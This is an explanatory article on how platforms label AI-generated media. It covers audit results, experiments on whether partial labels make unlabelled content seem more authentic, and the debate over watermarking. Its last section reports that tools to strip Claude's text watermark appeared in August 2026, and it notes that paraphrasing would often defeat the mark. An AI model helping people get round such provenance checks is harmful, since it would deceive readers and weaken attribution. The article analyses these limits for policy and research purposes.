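Most people never run a detector. They rely on a platform to read the marks and display a label, which adds another point where the marks can be lost. In October 2025 the news outlet Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, about a third. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new items, as described in *Indicator's AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. The table compares those results with the results of the uploads by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

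| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

Instagram seems to have improved greatly between the two audits, but they used different generators, and the second tested very few files, all uploaded from one account per platform.

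Some of the failures come from platforms and generators using different marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* notes that in March, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube all missed. Meta had recorded their origin in a standard photo-metadata field instead of a Content Credential. But different marks can't explain why TikTok labelled neither of the two OpenAI files in September, since both carried Content Credentials, which TikTok says it reads.

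Even when a platform labels content, the label may be hard to see. On 40% of the labelled Instagram posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, the label appeared only in the post's description.

Their most useful figure comes from posts that other people had uploaded. Three of the researchers examined 400 posts found with keywords such as "flood" and "war", and identified 43 deepfakes, meaning synthetic content that could pass for genuine. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, had an AI label. At least 7.5% of the unlabeled posts were therefore deepfakes, compared with 11% of all 400 posts, so a missing label was only weak evidence that a post was not a deepfake. These rates apply only to posts found with those keywords. The researchers also counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

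### Whether labels make unlabelled content more convincing

A missing label does more harm if people take it as a sign that the content is genuine. Psychologists first studied this inference in fact-checking. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people believed the headlines without warnings slightly more. They called this the implied truth effect. The increase was about a third the size of the drop in belief for the headlines with warnings.

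Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with AI labels. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the event in each post had happened. A control group saw no labels. For everyone else, they labelled three of the six AI images, chosen at random, as either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

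The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), a small effect about a fifth the size of the first.

The same experiment also produced the closest result to a failed replication. The increase was statistically significant for real photographs, but smaller and not significant for unlabelled AI images, which matter most for deception. People may only have become more willing to accept real pictures, which would be a benefit. But the difference between the two kinds of image wasn't significant either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say their sample was too small to settle the question.

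*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports an effect in the same direction from a much larger project. In two survey experiments with 11,044 participants in total, labelling only some of the AI-generated media made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less likely to believe posts whose claims were true.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 participants in the United States and the EU judge posts that paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

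People tended to treat the label as evidence about the claim. Labels helped them slightly in rejecting false claims with AI-generated images, as they judged 84.9% of these posts correctly when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated ones. Their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where zero means guessing, a drop that only just reached statistical significance. Labels had no measurable effect on belief in true claims with human-made images, which should also have risen if labels made people trust unlabelled content in general.

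Even if watermarks and detectors caught every AI-generated image, people could still make false claims with human-made ones. If someone posts a real photograph of an old flood and says it happened yesterday, a clean scan is correct but may still make the lie more believable.

Some people distrust pictures even when they have no AI label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 adults in the UK a news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Many participants thought the real photograph was synthetic, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. In some settings, then, people may be too suspicious of images in general for a missing label to reassure them.

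### Whether partial labelling does more harm than good

The German figures give a rough estimate of when labelling does more good than harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered perceived authenticity by 0.091, while exposure to labels raised it by 0.019 for unlabelled images. If these effects are the same at any level of coverage, labelling lowers average belief in AI images when platforms label more than about 17% of them. At the 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes, average belief would fall by about 0.017.

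The estimate is crude because the experiment tested only one level of coverage, with half of the AI images labelled. The average also doesn't account for which images get labelled. If most labels go on harmless pictures, the deceptive ones only gain credibility. Pawelczyk and colleagues make the related point that a tiny increase in belief can still matter when it applies to a very large number of misleading posts.

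Telling people how the labels work may not be enough. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which the implied truth effect persisted after participants had been told the labelling policy. Pennycook and colleagues removed the effect by adding "Verified" labels to some headlines. The equivalent for pictures would be a "Human-made" label, perhaps based on a camera's signed metadata. A picture without that label would then look unchecked instead of approved, but genuine photographs from cameras that don't sign their files could also look doubtful.

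Stacking could make false reassurance worse if people trust a scan more because it checks for several marks, but the evidence for this is weak. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that people rated more detailed AI labels as clearer and more trustworthy, but its research questions were about perceptions and engagement, not accuracy. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured accuracy, and their labels didn't make people more confident in their judgments, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *AI labels in practice*. None of these experiments varied the number of layers behind a label. A message such as "four checks found nothing" could plausibly raise people's trust more than their accuracy, but this hasn't been tested.

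### Honest disclosure and careless misuse

Defenders of marking can reply that it helps honest people disclose their use of AI and catches people who pass on synthetic content without thinking, and that it was never meant to stop determined deceivers. If most AI-generated content comes from these first two groups, marks can be very useful even if every skilled forger avoids them. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), the legal scholar Lilian Edwards doubts the value of labelling duties, but expects ordinary people to go along with automatic marks while the unscrupulous evade them. She thinks watermarks will probably remain effective in general consumer and commercial use.

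The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues supports part of this argument. It covered 500 posts, including 100 found with keywords such as "madewithai". Of the synthetic posts, 58% had a platform label or a visible disclosure in the picture. Labelling was much more common among the posts found with AI keywords, whose creators had little to hide. In 14 posts, the only AI marking in the picture itself was a small Gemini sign in the corner, though at least eight of these also had a platform label or a caption that mentioned AI. The people who posted these 14 didn't crop out a visible mark, so they are unlikely to have attacked an invisible one.

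Much AI-generated content fits neither group well. In 2025 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that accounts specialising in automated AI content produced over 80% of the synthetic imagery in TikTok's search results. Platforms and creators had labelled only about half of the AI content there. In a follow-up study that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, TikTok had labelled just 1% of these accounts' posts, and the creators had labelled 30%.

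These accounts have a commercial reason to avoid labels, since other studies have found that labelled content can attract less engagement, though they may not be trying to deceive anyone about a particular event. Marks that generators add by default could reach a lot of this material if the accounts don't remove them. The figures predate the EU's marking duty, so they don't show whether that has happened.

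The defence is a reasonable argument for adding marks, but it doesn't support treating a clean scan as evidence of authenticity. A system that works by catching honest and careless people will still return clean scans for content from people who set out to deceive. Edwards worries that courts and automated moderation systems will read too much into the presence or absence of marks. A checking tool could reduce this risk by listing the providers whose marks it looked for and stating that other generators exist.

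### The removal tools of August 2026

The division between honest users and deceivers became less clear soon after Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text. Within days, developers released tools advertised as removing the watermark. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*, reports that US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week. The most popular tool, by the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer, took about five hours to build and soon had more than 14,000 stars on the software site GitHub, a sign of interest that doesn't measure how many people used it.

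Few of the watermark removal tools had been shown to work. *SC Media's Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported on 13 August that nobody had verified the tools' claims, because Anthropic hadn't released its detection methods. Many of the tools removed only metadata or hidden characters. That leaves Claude's watermark intact, so someone who uses one may publish marked text believing it is clean.

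Removing the watermark itself requires substantial rewriting, and SC Media reported that Meyer admitted his tool couldn't yet do this. Six days later, Stanciuc said the tool also rewrites the text, though still without a guarantee. Paraphrasing experiments suggest that a thorough rewrite would often remove the watermark, but most users can't check whether it has because access to Anthropic's detector is restricted.

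Meyer says he supports attribution but objects to this method because the watermark appears whether Claude wrote a text or only helped edit it. Edwards says some fiction writers have similar fears for their reputations. If people with nothing to hide start removing marks because they expect readers to misunderstand them, the share of unmarked text will grow among the users that marking is supposed to reach.
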